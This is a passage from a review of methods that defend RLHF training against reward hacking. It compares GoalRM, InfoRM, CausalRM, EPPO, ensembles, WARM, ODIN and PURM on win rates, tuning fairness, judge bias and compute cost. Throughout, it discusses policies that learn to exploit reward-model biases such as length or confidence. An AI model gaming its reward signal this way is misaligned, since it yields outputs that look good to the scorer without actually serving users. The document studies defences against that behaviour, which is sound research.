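| Ordinary | 67.8 | 83.1 | 29 | 31 | 35 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 | 37 | 39 | 35 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

"Familiar" problems come from the two datasets that supplied the training data, and "new" ones come from five others. All three judges rated the CausalRM policy best but ranked the others differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the InfoRM policy no better than the ordinary one, while Kimi-k2.5 ranked it second. With only one judge, the ranking of the baselines would have depended on the choice of judge.

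As on the MATH test, InfoRM collapsed on the new problems, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 49.9%. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with ODIN and the MMD penalty only on fixed pairs of answers, so their results do not show how a policy would behave under either.

### Where the rankings agree

Win rates from different papers are not comparable. A score of 32 against EPPO and a win rate of 50.3% against GPT-4o involve different opponents, judges and policies, so the ranking within each study is more informative. The table gives each method's lead over an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty or other correction, in points on that study's own measure. PURM's figures come from policies at their peaks, and the last column uses the familiar mathematics problems.

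| Method | EPPO study | InfoRM, four policies | PURM study | CausalRM, dialogue (Qwen3-Max) | CausalRM, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | +13 | +15 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble, mean | +8 | +13 | −2 | – | – |
| Ensemble, minimum | +13 | +12 | +1 | – | – |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | +13 | +11 | −1 | – | – |
| WARM | +13 | +6 | – | – | – |
| ODIN | +16 | – | – | – | – |
| InfoRM | +22 | own method | – | +7 | −20 |
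| RRM | – | – | 0 | – | – |
| The study's own method | +31 | +27 | +6 | +21 | +6 |

The ensembles clearly beat the ordinary reward model only in the first two columns. Those columns come from overlapping teams, which compared policies after training, when the policy trained with the ordinary model had already deteriorated. Sun and colleagues compared each policy at its best, which leaves out most of the benefit of preventing a later collapse. The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that ensembles are more useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop training than to one who can.

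InfoRM's ranking varied the most. It was the best older method when its own developers ran the comparison, roughly level with GoalRM in Yang and colleagues' dialogue test, and last on mathematics. No rule for combining ensemble members was consistently best. All the ensembles in these studies started from one pretrained model, so the comparisons don't include a pretrain ensemble, the kind that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

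### Uneven tuning and biased judges

The teams tuned their own methods more carefully than competing ones. Miao and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for EPPO and tuned the weight by hand for each policy and task, settling on 35 for dialogue and 25 for summaries with Llama3-8B. They also searched over KL weights and the variance penalty, but they ran ODIN and InfoRM with the settings their developers recommended. Such a search can produce a lead even when the method is no better. If eight settings are equally good and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the eight will on average look 2.8 points better than it is.

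Recommended settings may also fail on a new task. For example, InfoRM's recommended compression may have been too strong for mathematics. PURM's performance depends on the weight of its uncertainty penalty. Sun and colleagues found that without the penalty, PURM performed about like an ordinary reward model, and that at a weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. They reported PURM's results at a weight of 10 but kept the ensembles' variance penalty at 0.5, the value used in earlier work.

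Outside mathematics, language models judged the comparisons. A judge biased towards long or confident answers overrates a policy that has learned to exploit that bias and underrates a defence that removed it. Miao and colleagues checked some of their results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two human experts. Against PPO with a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, the humans preferred EPPO 49% to 19%, close to GPT-4's 51% to 20%. The check covered only the KL and length penalties, so no human compared EPPO with the ensembles, WARM, ODIN or InfoRM.

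Independent replications are scarce. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), which proposes no rival reward model, found that none of WARM, InfoRM or RRM could stop a bias tied to quality in the preference data without losing quality. Other comparisons of WARM come from papers proposing competing methods. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), WARM reduced the fall in win rate during PPO with Gemma2-2B, but PAR, the reward-shaping method the paper proposes, finished highest.

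### Combining defences

Some teams have combined a modified reward model with a penalty on the policy. Against a policy trained with ODIN alone, EPPO with an ordinary reward model scored 65 on average, and EPPO with ODIN scored 70. Against InfoRM alone, the corresponding scores were 59 and 65. The reward model and the penalty therefore seem to contribute separately, although GPT-4 was the only judge.

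Adding a KL penalty to InfoRM lowered its scores on helpful prompts but raised them on harmless ones. The later InfoRM work tested another penalty, based on the feature distance it uses to detect reward hacking. On helpful prompts across the four policies, InfoRM alone scored 44 to 48 against InfoRM with this distance penalty, while InfoRM with a KL penalty scored 27 to 33. On harmless prompts, the KL penalty raised the score from 37–42 to about 47.

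None of these studies tested an ensemble of disentangled reward models, such as five versions of ODIN, although the two defences target different errors. Suppose a single model's error variance is 1, made up of 0.3 from a shared length bias, 0.2 from other shared errors and 0.5 from individual errors, all independent. Averaging five models lowers the total to 0.6. Removing the length bias completely from one model lowers it to 0.7, and doing both lowers it to 0.3. The real gain could be smaller, because ODIN does not remove all of the length bias and could strengthen another bias in all five models.

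### What each defence costs

The table counts the resources that each defence needs for its reward models. Memory and passes refer to scoring answers while the policy trains.

| Defence | Training runs | Networks in memory | Passes per answer | Extra data | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 | None | Combining rule, any penalty weight |
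| Several heads on one network | 1, plus brief head training | 1 | 1 | None | Number of heads, stopping point, penalty weight |
| LoRA ensemble of eight | 8 sets of adapters | 1, plus adapters | 8 | None | Adapter rank, penalty weight |
| WARM with six models | 6 | 1 | 1 | None | Range of training settings, models to merge |
| PURM | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | Penalty weight, number of past answers to compare |
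| ODIN | 1 | 1 | 1 | Answer lengths | Two loss weights |
| DIR or MMD penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | Bias labels | Penalty weight, and bins for MMD |
| InfoRM | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | Summary size, compression weight |
| CausalRM | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | Two summary sizes, five loss weights |
| RRM | 2, one to filter the pairs | 1 | 1 | Pairs built from existing answers | Share of pairs to keep, filter threshold |

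The table leaves out pretrain ensembles, which need extra pretraining runs that only a few organisations could afford. Among the other designs, the least expensive does not necessarily protect as well as the rest. Fu and Xue cite an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than several linear heads on one network.

On one machine with eight H20 processors, Yang and colleagues took 6.2 hours to train an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics and 6.5 hours to train CausalRM, while PPO took 26.1 hours. Training five ordinary reward models one after another would take 31 hours, longer than the PPO run.

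Memory can be a tighter limit than time. PPO with a KL penalty needs four networks (the policy, a copy of the initial policy, a value network and the reward model), and an ensemble of five reward models raises that to eight. At 16 bits per parameter, five 8-billion-parameter reward models occupy 80 GB. Total memory less than doubles, because the reward models are no longer training and need no gradients or optimiser state.

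Reward-model accuracy is a poor guide to the best penalty weight, so developers may need a separate PPO run for each value they try. At 26.1 hours per run, trying eight values takes about 209 hours, almost seven times as long as training the five ordinary reward models. A defence that adds only one network but has a sensitive setting can therefore take longer to train and tune than an ensemble that works with its default settings.
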